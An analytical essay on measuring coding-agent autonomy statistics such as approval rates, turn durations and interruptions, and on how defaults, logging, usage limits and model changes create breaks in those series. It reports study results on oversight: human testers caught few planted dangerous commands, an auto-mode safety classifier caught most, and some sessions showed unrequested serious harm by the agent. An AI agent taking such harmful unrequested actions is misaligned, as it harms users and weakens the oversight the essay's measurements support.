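Suppose a user sees 100 prompts in a week, approves 97 and rejects 3. Auto mode then removes 90 routine prompts that the user would have approved, leaving 10, of which the user approves 7 and rejects the same 3. The approval rate falls from 97% to 70%, even though the user hasn't changed any decisions and the agent stops a tenth as often. The same effect occurs whenever a product removes mostly routine prompts.

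In this case the rate is 1 − 3/n, where n is the number of prompts left. It is 94% with 50 prompts left and 40% with 5, so it falls slowly at first and then quickly. The classifier will also block some of the actions the user would have rejected. If it blocks 2 of the 3, the user sees 8 prompts and approves 7, and the rate is about 88%. Nobody can tell which of these happened from the rate alone. Prompts per session and rejections per 100 agent actions are easier to interpret, because neither divides by the number of prompts.

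The remaining prompts also have different causes. In auto mode, users mostly see a prompt because a rule always requires approval, or because Claude Code has fallen back to manual approval after the classifier blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Other prompts go to people who chose to stay in Manual mode, who may read them more carefully than the average user did.

People who repeat the figure can easily get its denominator wrong. Mboizi (2026), in *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users*, writes that 97% of users accept permission requests, but the figure is the share of prompts that users accept. Every user could reject some prompts, as the user in the example does each week, and the figure could still be 97%.

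Plan approvals may be a better measure of users' attention. When Claude presents a plan for a task, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for individual permission prompts. Auto mode still shows the plan approval dialog, so the change of default should distort its rejection rate less. The rate would still change if people started using plans for different kinds of work.

Anthropic measured how much oversight the old prompts provided by giving 1,053 paid testers a coding task. Partway through each session, the research vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

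The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers may do better in practice. Anthropic also published the study to justify a decision it had already made. Still, the result matters to readers who keep the August step because they worry about unsupervised work, since a person may not have really been checking the work in every Manual session before it. The decline over a session also means that people might read the few remaining prompts more closely, which would lower the approval rate for a reason other than arithmetic.

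### Comparisons between auto and manual sessions

Until August 14, most people in auto mode had chosen it. After that, the group included nearly everyone on the affected plans who hadn't chosen something else. Any average for auto mode users therefore has a break on that date, even if auto mode works as before.

For example, Anthropic reports that among its Team and Enterprise customers, auto mode users ship about 25% more pull requests (batches of code changes submitted for review). Suppose 20 of 100 developers have chosen auto mode and ship 10 pull requests a week each, while the other 80 ship 8, a gap of 25%. The new default then moves 70 of the 80 to auto mode, and everyone's pace stays the same. The auto mode average falls to about 8.4, and the gap shrinks to less than 6%. Auto mode would seem to have become less useful, even though the original gap came entirely from which developers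 had chosen it.

The same problem affects Anthropic's comparison of harmful actions. Among sessions its safety systems flagged in May and June, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. People who adopted auto mode early may have worked on different tasks or set up their projects more carefully. If Anthropic repeats the analysis with autumn data, the two groups will contain different people, so a rise in the auto mode rate wouldn't show that the classifier had got worse.

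Tracking the same users before and after the switch avoids this problem. Grouping people by the mode they used in July, whatever mode they use now, also avoids it.

### Plans, background agents and queued messages

Interface changes can affect turn counts and durations even when the agent does the same work. In plan mode, for example, Claude first explores the code and writes a plan, and normally can't edit the source until the user approves it. Suppose planning takes 5 minutes and the work takes 40. Without plan mode, the log shows one turn of 45 minutes. With it, the log may show turns of 5 and 40 minutes, or a single turn that also includes the time the user spent reading the plan.

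The permission mode also becomes harder to classify, because the first option in the approval dialog normally accepts the plan and switches the session to auto mode. A script that records only the starting mode would label the session as plan mode, even though Claude then made all the edits without manual approval. Recording the mode for each action prevents this mislabeling. According to the changelog, Claude Code has included the permission mode in its telemetry on tool decisions since October 15.

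Background agents have a larger effect. On August 13, one day before the default changed, Anthropic made most subagents in interactive sessions run in the background. Suppose the main agent works for 5 minutes, a subagent works for 20, and the main agent then needs 2 minutes to summarise the result. If the main agent waits for the subagent, the turn lasts 27 minutes. If the subagent runs in the background, the turn can end after 5 minutes, and a notification restarts the main agent later.

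A script that starts a turn only when a person sends a message would record one 5-minute turn and might drop the last 2 minutes. A script that starts a turn on any message would record two turns, of 5 and 2 minutes. Either way, measured turn duration falls sharply even though the user leaves the agent alone for just as long. The change could therefore hide part of an increase caused by auto mode on the following day. On October 16, Anthropic also made the main conversation's subagents always run in the background in the desktop app and VS Code, so the same drop may appear twice in a series that covers all three interfaces.

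A more stable measure is the time from a human message until the main agent and all its subagents have stopped working. It is 27 minutes in both versions of the example. Calculating it requires subagent timestamps, which a log of the main conversation may not include.

Claude Code queues messages that users send while the agent is working, so the measured length of a turn depends on when a script starts a new one. If someone sends three follow-up messages during a 30-minute run, a script that starts a new turn whenever the user presses Enter will split the run into four short turns, while one that starts a turn when the model receives the message will count one 30-minute turn. A redesign that delivers messages sooner, or several at once, changes the second script's turn count.

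The clearest dated case is a key that Anthropic added on September 17, which interrupted the current turn and sent every queued message at once. On September 23, Anthropic changed the key so that it moves running tools to the background and no longer cancels the turn. Using the key to add a detail would therefore have caused an interruption on September 20 but not on September 25. Interruptions per turn may have risen temporarily between the two changes, and anyone who used September 20 as a baseline could wrongly conclude that users had begun to interrupt less.

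Since August 7, one Claude Code session has been able to send messages to another, which may then begin work without human involvement. The log needs to record the sender of each message. Otherwise, messages between agents could count as human interventions, and autonomy would appear to fall as agents coordinated more.

Timeouts on permission prompts can change the length of the longest turns. Auto mode still asks for approval before certain dangerous deletion commands, and before September 23 an unattended session could wait all night for an answer. Since then, Claude Code has denied the command after two minutes and told Claude to rewrite it. If a script counts waiting time, a turn that used to last nine hours might now last one. The 99.9th percentile of turn length could therefore drop even though the agent can now keep working instead of getting stuck.

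### Usage limits and prices

A usage limit can keep a series flat while the behaviour it tracks changes. Suppose a vendor stops every turn at 40 minutes, and 3 in every 1,000 turns would otherwise run longer. Those three turns all end at 40 minutes, so the 99.9th percentile is 40 minutes. If users then give the agent bigger tasks and 10 in 1,000 turns would run longer, some of them for hours, the percentile is still 40 minutes. It stays there as long as more than 0.1% of turns would pass the limit.

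Statisticians call such data censored, because they show only that the uncut duration would have been at least 40 minutes. The share of turns that end at the limit, which rises from 0.3% to 1% in the example, is still somewhat informative, and a maintainer should report it next to the percentile. If the vendor later raises the limit to 60 minutes, the percentile could jump to 60 on the same day. The increase in running time would be real, but the demand for it would have built up over the previous months.

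Anthropic added a limit of roughly this kind to Claude Code on September 29, when it gave background commands a default time limit of 30 minutes. On October 2 it removed the limit for interactive sessions but kept it for unattended ones. The limit didn't cap whole turns, because it applied to single commands and Claude could continue after one stopped. A series of interactive sessions might show a small dip over those three days, while a series of unattended runs could have a lasting break.

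Anthropic's subscriptions limit how much someone can use Claude in a five-hour window and in a week, so they can stop a turn at any length. Longer turns are more likely to reach a limit. Suppose a user's allowance covers three hours of agent work per window, and turns start at random moments within those three hours. A 10-minute turn has about a 6% chance of reaching the limit, and a 60-minute turn has a 33% chance. The limits therefore reduce the number of very long turns without producing the cluster of identical durations that a fixed cap would. Analysts can detect this effect only if the log records which turns ended because of a limit.

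The direction of the effect depends on how the product handles the interruption. Since August 17, Claude Code has by default resumed work automatically once a usage limit resets. Suppose the agent works for 40 minutes, waits two hours for the reset and works for another 50 minutes. Before the change, the user had to come back and tell it to continue, which gave two turns of 40 and 50 minutes. After the change, the log may show one turn of 210 minutes, or 90 if the script leaves out the wait. Human messages per session fall in either case. The agent does need less help, but that is because the software restarts it.

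Smaller changes to limits can still affect the longest runs. On August 7, Anthropic removed a cap of 200 subagents per session, which had prevented long sessions from starting new ones. On October 5, it replaced a budget of 200 web searches per interactive session with one that refills by 100 an hour. Both changes should allow the longest sessions to continue but barely affect the median. A tighter limit doesn't always shorten turns. In mid-September, Anthropic changed the default size for multi-agent workflows on the Pro plan to "small", and the same job might take longer with fewer agents sharing the work.

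Usage limits can also change where sessions begin and end. Since October 19, Claude Code has warned Pro and Max users when resuming an old conversation would use a noticeable part of their five-hour allowance, and has offered to start a new one. If many users accept, they will split their work into more sessions, and interventions per session will fall, as they do with a shorter idle cutoff.

For customers who pay per token (a small unit of text that models process), a price cut makes long runs and extra subagents cheaper, so it probably raises turn duration and actions per turn. These effects are hard to isolate because price cuts often arrive with a new model. On November 9, for example, Anthropic made Fable 5.2 the default Fable model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than Fable 5.1. Any increase in long runs after that date could come from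 the lower price or the new model.

Subscribers pay a fixed fee, so a change in what counts toward their usage limit changes how much work they get for that fee. When classifier calls stopped counting on August 7, auto mode users could do slightly more work before reaching their limit. Anthropic describes the overhead as a small number of tokens per tool call, so the change probably had little direct effect on turn duration. It may have had a larger effect by removing a reason to avoid auto mode.

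Turn duration in mid-August is especially hard to interpret. Within five days, Anthropic moved subagents to the background, made auto mode the default and began resuming sessions after a limit reset. The first change would shorten recorded turns and the other two would probably lengthen them, so large effects could cancel out and leave the median flat. A maintainer can start with sessions that used no subagents and reached no limit, because only the switch to auto mode should have affected them directly. If their turns got longer after August 14, auto mode is a likely cause. Another possible cause is Opus 5, which Anthropic had made the default Opus model on July 24, because some users may still have been adjusting to it.

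## Check for a change of model

A new model can change an autonomy series even when the vendor doesn't change the logging, defaults or usage limits. This is normally a behaviour shift, because the agent actually works differently. But a new model often has opposing effects on the same measure, so a flat series doesn't show that the new model behaves like the old one.

### Speed, task size and questions

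An agent spends part of each turn generating text and part waiting for tools to run. A faster model shortens only the generation. Anthropic said when it released Fast Mode for Opus 4.6 that it generates output 2.5 times as fast as the regular version. Suppose a turn lasts 40 minutes, with 30 spent on generation and 10 on running tests. In Fast Mode, generation takes 12 minutes and the tests still take 10, so the turn lasts 22 minutes. Turn duration falls by 45%, even though the agent does the same work with the same supervision.

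A maintainer can't correct for this with a single factor. If the 40 minutes had included 10 minutes of generation and 30 minutes of tests, Fast Mode would only have cut the turn to 34 minutes. Some very long turns contain almost no generation. Jellyfish found an agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process to finish.

Users may also respond to a better or faster model by giving it bigger tasks. If the tasks in the first example grow by about 80%, the 22-minute turn takes 40 minutes again. The series then shows no change, even though the agent does more work per turn. Counting actions per turn would reveal the growth.

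A third effect comes from how often the model stops to ask the user a question. Suppose a job takes 40 minutes and the old model stops after 15 to ask which of two libraries to use. The log shows turns of 15 and 25 minutes and one extra human message. If the new model chooses a library itself, the log shows a single turn of 40 minutes. The agent worked longer without a human, but only because it made a choice it used to leave to the user.

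A change of model probably matters most for the longest turns. In Anthropic's February study, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35% of stops.

A model's speed can also affect how often users interrupt it. Users gave slowness, hanging or excessive work as the reason for 17% of interruptions, according to Claude's classification. Experienced users interrupt in about 9% of turns, so if the 17% applies to them, a model that removed this cause entirely would lower their rate by about 1.5 percentage points.

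### The rise in the longest turns

In the same study, the 99.9th percentile of turn duration in Claude Code rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Anthropic describes the increase as smooth across model releases, and argues that each launch should have produced a sharp jump if autonomy depended purely on capability. It suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also played a part. Over the same months, the median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was relatively stable.

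The chart shows a 7-day rolling average, but this smoothing would not have hidden a large jump. A sudden increase of 10 minutes would raise the average by about 1.4 minutes a day for a week. The trend was about 20 minutes in 100 days, or 0.2 minutes a day, so the curve would have been several times steeper than usual that week.

Small steps are harder to detect. Suppose the daily values scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 3 minutes (an invented figure). The averages of two separate weeks would then typically differ by about 1.6 minutes by chance, so nobody could tell a 2-minute step at a launch from noise. There were also few launches to examine. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 on September 29, just as the rise begins, so there is little earlier data to compare it with. The small Haiku 4.5 followed in October and Opus 4.5 in late November.

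A more capable model could also have lengthened the longest turns without causing a jump. If it added 10 minutes but users moved to it over ten weeks, the average increase would be 0.14 minutes a day, which looks much like the trend. Jellyfish suggests that users need time to explore a new model before they give it longer tasks. The model's speed could also have offset part of the increase.

Growth in the user base could also hide a jump among established users. If new users double the number of turns but add none of the very long ones, the 99.9th percentile of all turns is only the 99.8th percentile of established users' turns. The turn-duration chart covers all interactive use, whereas Anthropic's charts of auto-approval and interruptions by experience include only people who signed up after September 19, 2025. Plotting turn duration for a fixed group of users would be a better test of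 the claim.

Anthropic's cautious conclusion probably holds, because even if a new model made the longer turns possible, users still had to adopt it and give it longer work. But the smooth curve doesn't show how much of the rise came from the models. It also doesn't establish Anthropic's further suggestion that existing models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice.

The study also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. As Anthropic acknowledges, that figure measures how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the model runs, so it isn't directly comparable with turn duration.

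From mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic thinks the doubling of the user base and a shift from hobby projects to more tightly defined work tasks after the holidays may have contributed. If the holiday explanation is right, the early January peak was also partly a temporary holiday effect, and the increase from 25 to 45 minutes overstates the lasting change.

### Upgrades, retirements and suspensions

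An optional upgrade spreads as users gain access and decide to switch. OpenAI (2026) introduced GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex, its coding agent, to Pro users first and then extended it to other plans. Enterprise and Edu workspace owners have to enable access. A series covering all plans would probably show a change of slope, so the change record should include the date each plan gained access as well as the launch date.

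Retiring a model forces its remaining users to switch. In July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini from Codex on August 31 for people signed in with ChatGPT. Sessions that use an API key kept both models, so they can serve as a comparison group, though developers who pay through the API may use the agent differently.

The number of people who switch on the retirement date may be small. *The Codex Model Sunset* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that in an earlier round of retirements, Codex users who signed in with ChatGPT and used whatever the model menu offered didn't have to do anything. People who stay with an old model until the end may have unusual reasons, such as a scheduled task nobody has updated.

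These breaks will recur. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it will generally retire models two generations back, and gives December 23, 2026 as the date when GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra leave Codex. The holidays around that date also change who is working and on what, which makes the effect of the model change harder to isolate. Comparing early December with mid-January would avoid most of the holiday effect.

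Sometimes a planned removal doesn't happen. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, published on August 28, proposed to stop supplying models to the coding tool Cursor on November 12. OpenAI extended access beyond that date and then reached a new agreement, according to Business Today's *OpenAI reverses course, keeps GPT 6 models on SpaceX owned Grok Build*. A maintainer who had entered November 12 as a break should correct the entry. Some developers may still have changed models or tools after the August announcement, so there could be a smaller, gradual change before November.

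The Cursor case also shows how to estimate the largest effect that removing a model could have. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* quotes Cursor's chief executive as saying that OpenAI models serve about 5% of user traffic. If the auto-approve share were 20 points higher in those sessions than in the rest, moving them all to other models would lower the overall share by only 1 point, assuming they became like the other sessions. The 99.9th percentile of turn duration could change much more, because that 5% of traffic could contain every turn that exceeds it.

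According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and suspended it on June 12, after the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it withdrew the model from everyone. It restored access on July 1.

Willison (2026) ran a script to find out when the model would stop responding, and lost access at 6:59 p.m. Pacific time on June 12. It was already June 13 in UTC, which many logs use.

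If turns got longer on June 9 and shorter again after June 12, the model would be a likely cause, since few other changes would start and stop on the same dates. However, June 13 and 14 fell on a weekend, and Anthropic's June report found that Claude Code users do less backend architecture and more agent design and gaming on weekends, which could also affect turn length. A 7-day average would also hide much of the effect, because a 10-minute rise that lasts three days lifts the average by only 4.3 minutes.

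July data can't simply be combined with June data. Fable 5 returned with a new safety classifier that, Anthropic says, flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so a session that starts with Fable 5 may include work by another model. Through July 7, users on Pro, Max, Team and some Enterprise plans could use only half of their weekly limit on Fable 5, and after that they needed usage credits. The change record should therefore treat June 9 to 12, July 1 to 7 and July 8 onward as separate periods.

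Retiring a model can also cause a measurement break if the maintainer uses that model to label sessions. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) lists November 30 as the tentative retirement date of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which labelled the Economic Index's November 2025 sample. Anthropic may be able to keep running it internally, but outsiders who rely on a hosted model have to compare it with its successor before it is retired.

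### Changes behind the same model name

A log can show the same model name before and after the model changes. Google planned to reroute requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash from December 1, 2026, according to TecAdmin. Software that used the old name would keep working, but with a different model. OpenAI's API instead returns an error when software requests a retired model, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), so the break would appear as failed or missing sessions.

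Some model names are pointers to specific versions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* states that requests for "gpt-5.6" go to GPT-5.6 Sol. If a vendor points such a name at a different version, a log that records only the requested name won't show the change.

The same model can also behave differently when its reasoning effort changes, the setting that controls how much it thinks before answering. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes such a change in Claude Code and two others that overlapped with it or followed soon after. All three affected models whose names stayed the same.

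| Dates in 2026 | Change | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 to April 7 | Default effort lowered from high to medium | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| March 26 to April 10 | Bug repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| April 16 to April 20 | New instruction limited the length of Claude's messages | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

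Anthropic lowered the default effort because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen. Medium effort avoided those waits, so the change should have shortened the longest turns in particular. Most users kept the new default. Someone who compared February with March could have mistaken the reduction in Claude's thinking for a drop in the autonomy people gave it.

The bug's effect is harder to predict. Claude lost the record of why it had made earlier edits and tool calls, and users reported repetition and odd choices of tools. Repetition would raise the number of actions per turn, and users who noticed it might interrupt more. Anthropic believes the bug also made users reach their usage limits sooner, which could have cut some turns short. An unrelated change in how Claude Code displays thinking suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so an analyst looking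 for its effect should start with resumed sessions in the other interfaces.

The April 16 instruction limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and normally 100 in its final response. Shorter text takes less time to generate, but the instruction also made Claude's coding worse, by 3% in one evaluation. Anthropic introduced the instruction on the day it launched Opus 4.7, so the model's first four days in Claude Code are a poor baseline for later weeks.

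Between March 4 and April 20, only the five days from April 11 to 15 were free of all three problems, and two fell on a weekend, so February is probably a better baseline for the older models. On April 23, Anthropic reset every subscriber's usage limits, which may have allowed a few days of unusually heavy use.

Outsiders couldn't have recorded all of these changes when they happened. Anthropic had explained the lower effort setting inside the product, but it didn't publish its account of the bug until four weeks after the bug was introduced. Its own staff struggled to distinguish the early complaints from normal variation, and at first neither their internal use nor their evaluations reproduced the problems. Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Maintainers should expect to add some entries to the change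 record weeks late, and then to revise what they had already written about the series.

### What to log

The log should record the model for every request, because one session can use several models. Each entry should include both the model name the software requested and the exact version that responded. If the vendor reveals only a general name, the maintainer should record that name and the date, and note that the exact version is unknown.

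When a request falls back to another model, as blocked Fable 5 requests do, the log should record the original model, the replacement and the reason. Otherwise a stricter safety classifier could look like a change in Fable 5 itself. The log also needs a separate field for speed mode, because the model's name alone may not show which mode a user chose. OpenAI says the latest Fast Mode for GPT-5.6 Sol is up to 2.5 times as fast as standard processing, so a change of mode could also be mistaken for a change in the model.

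The log should also record the effort setting and whether the user chose it or it was the default. Effort labels can't be compared directly between models. According to TecAdmin, GPT-5 has four effort levels, from minimal to high, while GPT-6.1 Terra has six, from none to max. Medium is the third level in both, but it may not mean the same amount of reasoning. Reasoning token counts, where the vendor reports them, give a better comparison.

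Finally, the log should include the version of the agent software, because a release can change the instructions sent to the model. Without the version, an analyst couldn't separate Claude Code sessions that included the April 16 instruction from later ones that didn't.

### Splitting the series by model

With these fields, a maintainer can plot each model separately and see whether the overall average changed because the models' behavior changed or because people switched models. In a hypothetical example, one model averages 12 actions per turn and another averages 8. If the first model's share of turns grows from 30% to 60%, the overall average rises from 9.2 to 10.4 actions, although neither model has changed. Publishing each model's share of turns next to its average lets readers see this shift in usage.

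The same calculation doesn't work for the 99.9th percentile, because the overall percentile isn't the weighted average of each model's percentile. The analyst has to look at the individual turns and count how many of the longest ones came from each model.

Splitting the data by model becomes misleading when users choose the model. Anthropic's June study of Claude Code found that Claude takes about 5 actions per prompt in novice sessions and 12 in expert sessions. Suppose a product has 20 experts and 80 novices who follow that pattern and each send the same number of prompts. A new model then arrives that behaves exactly like the old one, and 15 experts and 5 novices switch to it.

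| Group (invented user numbers) | Experts | Novices | Actions per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before the release | 20 | 80 | 6.4 |
| Users of the new model | 15 | 5 | 10.3 |
| Users of the old model | 5 | 75 | 5.4 |
| Everyone, after the release | 20 | 80 | 6.4 |

The only change is which users are in each group, but the split makes the new model appear to do almost twice as much per prompt as the old one, and makes the old one appear to have got worse. The unchanged total is the better guide here, which is a good reason to publish it alongside the split.

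Users choose different models for different work. According to Anthropic, Opus handles 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of conversations in chat and Cowork. A simple comparison of Opus and Sonnet across these products would therefore partly compare coding with chat. For its autonomy scores, Anthropic compared only Sonnet conversations, which removes the difference in model family but not differences in who picks Sonnet or what they use it for.

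The kind of work also changes over time. Anthropic found that the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026. A model released near the end of that period would have a different mix of tasks from one released at the start. To reduce this problem, the study controls for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family when it compares users by expertise. An analyst comparing models could do the same and control for expertise, although unmeasured differences between users would remain.

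In Jellyfish's data, the longest Opus 4.7 turns exceeded 150 minutes before settling near 90. This spike is not clear evidence against smooth change, because it could reflect the new model's abilities, its longer thinking, the habits of early adopters or a handful of unusual runs. In April, the default effort level was xhigh for Opus 4.7 and high for Opus 4.6. Jellyfish also dates its first Opus 4.7 values to mid-March, a month before the model's launch, which may be due to early access or an error in the dates or labels.

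Following the same users through the switch helps, as it does with auto mode, but people may switch because they are about to start a larger project. A forced replacement is less prone to this problem because the vendor chooses the date. For the August retirement of GPT-5.4, an analyst could select people who used it in Codex in July and compare those who had to switch with those who kept using it through an API key.

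## Run old and new side by side

A change record shows when a break may have happened but rarely how large it was, especially when several changes arrive in one week. The most direct way to measure the size is to run the old and new versions at the same time for an overlap period. A holiday or a rush of new users then affects both versions alike, so it doesn't distort the comparison. The maintainer has to plan the overlap before the release, because the old version is often unavailable afterwards.

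### Four designs

| Design | When it fits | What it identifies | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual logging | New events, session rule or duration script | The measurement effect | Running two instruments |
| Re-labelling stored transcripts | New classifier | The measurement effect of the new labels | Model calls and access to transcripts |
| Randomised holdback group | New default, interface, limit or model | The effect on behaviour, for as long as the group lasts | Some users go without the new version |
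| Randomised staggered release | The same changes, when everyone should have them soon | The effect in the first weeks | A slower release |

Dual logging applies both instruments to the same sessions, so any difference between the two figures comes from the instruments. A single release has to run both loggers. If the old logger runs only in the old version and the new logger only in the new one, the difference also includes the effects of everything else that changed between the versions.

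Re-labelling applies the same idea to classifiers by running the old and new ones on the same transcripts. This can be done after the switch, for any period with stored transcripts. Appel and colleagues re-labelled one sample, which gave a single estimate of the difference, 4 points. Because classifier error varies with the true share, it's better to re-label several months, with both high and low values. A language model may also label the same transcript differently on two runs. Running the old classifier twice on part of the sample shows how much of its disagreement with the new one is noise.

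A holdback group is a random sample of users who stay on the old version for a time after a release. The analyst should randomize users rather than sessions, because someone who worked in auto mode on Monday may read prompts differently on Tuesday. The analyst should compare users by the version they were assigned, even if some later switch. The comparison should also include users who had already set their default to Manual mode, because the step in the published series includes them.

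The holdback group should run the current release, with the old behaviour available as a setting. If the group stays on an old build, it also misses every later bug fix, and the gap between the groups no longer reflects a single change. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the experience of experts from 15 online platforms, describes this problem in many long experiments, where the company keeps adding changes to the treated group.

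A holdback also splits a step in the series into two parts. If a vendor holds back users who account for 5% of sessions, a step of 27.5 points first shows up as about 26 in the overall figure. The other 1.4 points appear when the holdback ends, so the change record needs both the release date and the date the holdback ended.

In a randomised staggered release, everyone gets the change, but a random draw decides when. Suppose a vendor releases a new default to a quarter of its users each week, and it raises their auto-approve share from 35% to 45%. The overall share rises over four weeks to 37.5%, 40%, 42.5% and 45%, which looks like a sudden change of slope. Comparing users who have the change with those still waiting shows the full 10-point effect in each of the first three weeks. By week four everyone has the change, so there is no comparison group left and this design can't show whether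 the effect fades in the second month.

Staggering changes without randomly assigning users and logging who got each change can make breaks harder to measure, because the changes blur together, as three did in Claude Code in spring 2026. Anthropic has since promised gradual rollouts and soak periods (trial time before a wider release) for any change that might make Claude less capable. If it also assigns users at random and records the assignments, it could measure the breaks with little extra work.

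Statistical offices combine several of these designs. *Estimation of discontinuities from the introduction of tablet based data collection* (Smith et al., 2024) recommends starting with a small experiment inside the regular survey. If that finds no major change, the office extends the new method and eventually keeps only a small part of the sample on the old one. A software vendor can follow the same order, with a small test, then a staggered release, then a holdback group.

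### How long to run it

Any overlap should cover whole weeks, because people do different work at weekends. Dual logging needs at least one week, and a second week shows whether the difference between the two logs is stable. Users don't see the second logger, so the overlap doesn't need extra time for them to adjust.

A change that users can see needs a longer side-by-side run. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) gives two reasons why an effect may change over time: interest in new technology wears off (novelty), or the effect grows as people get used to the change (primacy). Auto mode could cause either. Some users may try it for three days and go back to Manual mode, and others may need a month before they leave it running unattended.

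Most participants in the workshop behind *Evaluating for the Long Term* agreed that the size of an effect commonly changes after the first few days, but they disagreed about how much this matters. One platform discards the data from those days. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments. In 95% of them, the launch decision would have been the same after two weeks as after two months. They also cite a Pinterest test in which notification badges raised daily use by 7% at first but by only 2.5% later.

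The Netflix figure is reassuring for someone who only has to decide whether to launch, but someone maintaining a series needs to know the size of the effect. The Pinterest effect kept its sign but lost almost two thirds of its size, so a correction based on the early value would have been nearly three times as large as it should have been. These platforms measure things like visits and viewing, and coding agents may behave differently, but the risk seems at least as great when a change affects trust.

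Six to eight weeks is a reasonable test length for a new default. The analyst can plot the gap between the groups by week since the release and use the weeks after it levels off. If the gap is still changing when the test ends, the estimate is provisional. Short tests also include too many very active users, since occasional users may not open the program during a two-week test. Frequent users already auto-approve more, so a new default may change less for them.

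*SQR* (2018), a paper on how to expand releases in stages, reports that companies often leave long holdouts running and eventually stop them without learning anything. It recommends a long holdout only to answer a clear question, such as whether a feature that takes time to discover has an effect later. It makes sense to write down the question, the end date and the planned calculation before the release.

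### How many sessions it takes

Suppose a maintainer wants to estimate the difference in auto-approve share between a holdback group and an equally large group on the new version. If both shares are near *p*, and each group has *n* independent sessions, the 95% margin of error is

*d* = 1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Solving for *n* gives

*n* = 1.96² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

With a share of 40% and a margin of 1 point, this is 3.84 × 0.48 / 0.0001, or about 18,400 sessions per group.

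Sessions from the same person are not independent, though. Someone who auto-approved yesterday will probably do so today, so the tenth session from one user adds less information than the first session from another. The usual correction multiplies *n* by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*s* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *s* is the number of sessions per user and *ρ* is the correlation between two sessions of the same user. With 10 sessions per user and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so each group needs about 68,000 sessions from 6,800 users.

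Ignoring how a sample was chosen makes a result look more precise than it is. Polivka and Miller (1998), in *The CPS after the Redesign*, give the example of the US unemployment rate for April 1996. Ordinary statistical software gave a standard error of 0.075 points, but accounting for how the survey chooses households raised it to 0.107. An analyst who relied on the software would have planned a sample half as large as necessary.

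Collecting more sessions from the same people does little to narrow the margin. If a company splits 500 developers into two groups of 250 and records 10 sessions from each developer, the margin is 5.2 points, assuming the same share and correlation as before. Even with unlimited sessions, it would not fall below 4.7 points, because the differences between developers would remain. A small company has to accept a wide margin or compare each developer's share with their own share before the change, which removes some of those differences.

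For a step as large as 27.5 points, a 3-point margin is precise enough and requires only a ninth of the sample needed for a 1-point margin, or about 7,600 sessions from 760 users in each group. If nearly everyone gets the new version, the larger group adds almost no noise, so the holdback group needs only half as many users as it would with equal groups, or about 3,400 for the 1-point margin.

With a 1-point margin of error, the analyst will detect a true difference of 1 point only about half the time, because the interval will otherwise include zero. Raising the detection rate to 80% takes roughly twice as many sessions.

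Dual logging needs far fewer, because sessions on which the instruments agree cancel out. Let *f* be the share of sessions that only the new instrument counts as auto-approved, and *g* the share that only the old one does. The difference between the two figures is *f* − *g*, and the required number of sessions is

*n* = 1.96² × (*f* + *g* − (*f* − *g*)²) / *d*²

If the instruments disagree on 5% of sessions, with the new one higher on 4.5% and the old one higher on 0.5%, the new series is 4 points higher. Estimating that difference to within 1 point takes 3.84 × (0.05 − 0.0016) / 0.0001, or about 1,900 sessions. Running each instrument on a separate group of sessions would take almost twenty times as many in total.

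Pairing barely reduces the margin of error when the two methods rarely agree. In Anthropic's test of 1,053 dangerous commands, auto mode blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. The difference is 75.4 points, with a margin of error of 2.7 points using the paired formula. Treating the two sets of decisions as separate groups would have given a margin of 2.8 points.

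Disagreements can also cluster by user. For example, a logger that fails on one operating system fails in every session from that system's users. Drawing only one session per user for the comparison avoids this problem, and the 1,900 sessions then have to come from 1,900 different people.

Large vendors can reach these numbers easily. Anthropic's study of expertise in Claude Code used about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two sessions each. But the formulas work only for shares. A sample of 18,400 turns contains only about 18 above the 99.9th percentile, so comparing the longest turns during an overlap requires a much larger sample. Repeatedly resampling users and recalculating the percentile gives the margin of error.

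### The 1994 redesign of the US unemployment survey

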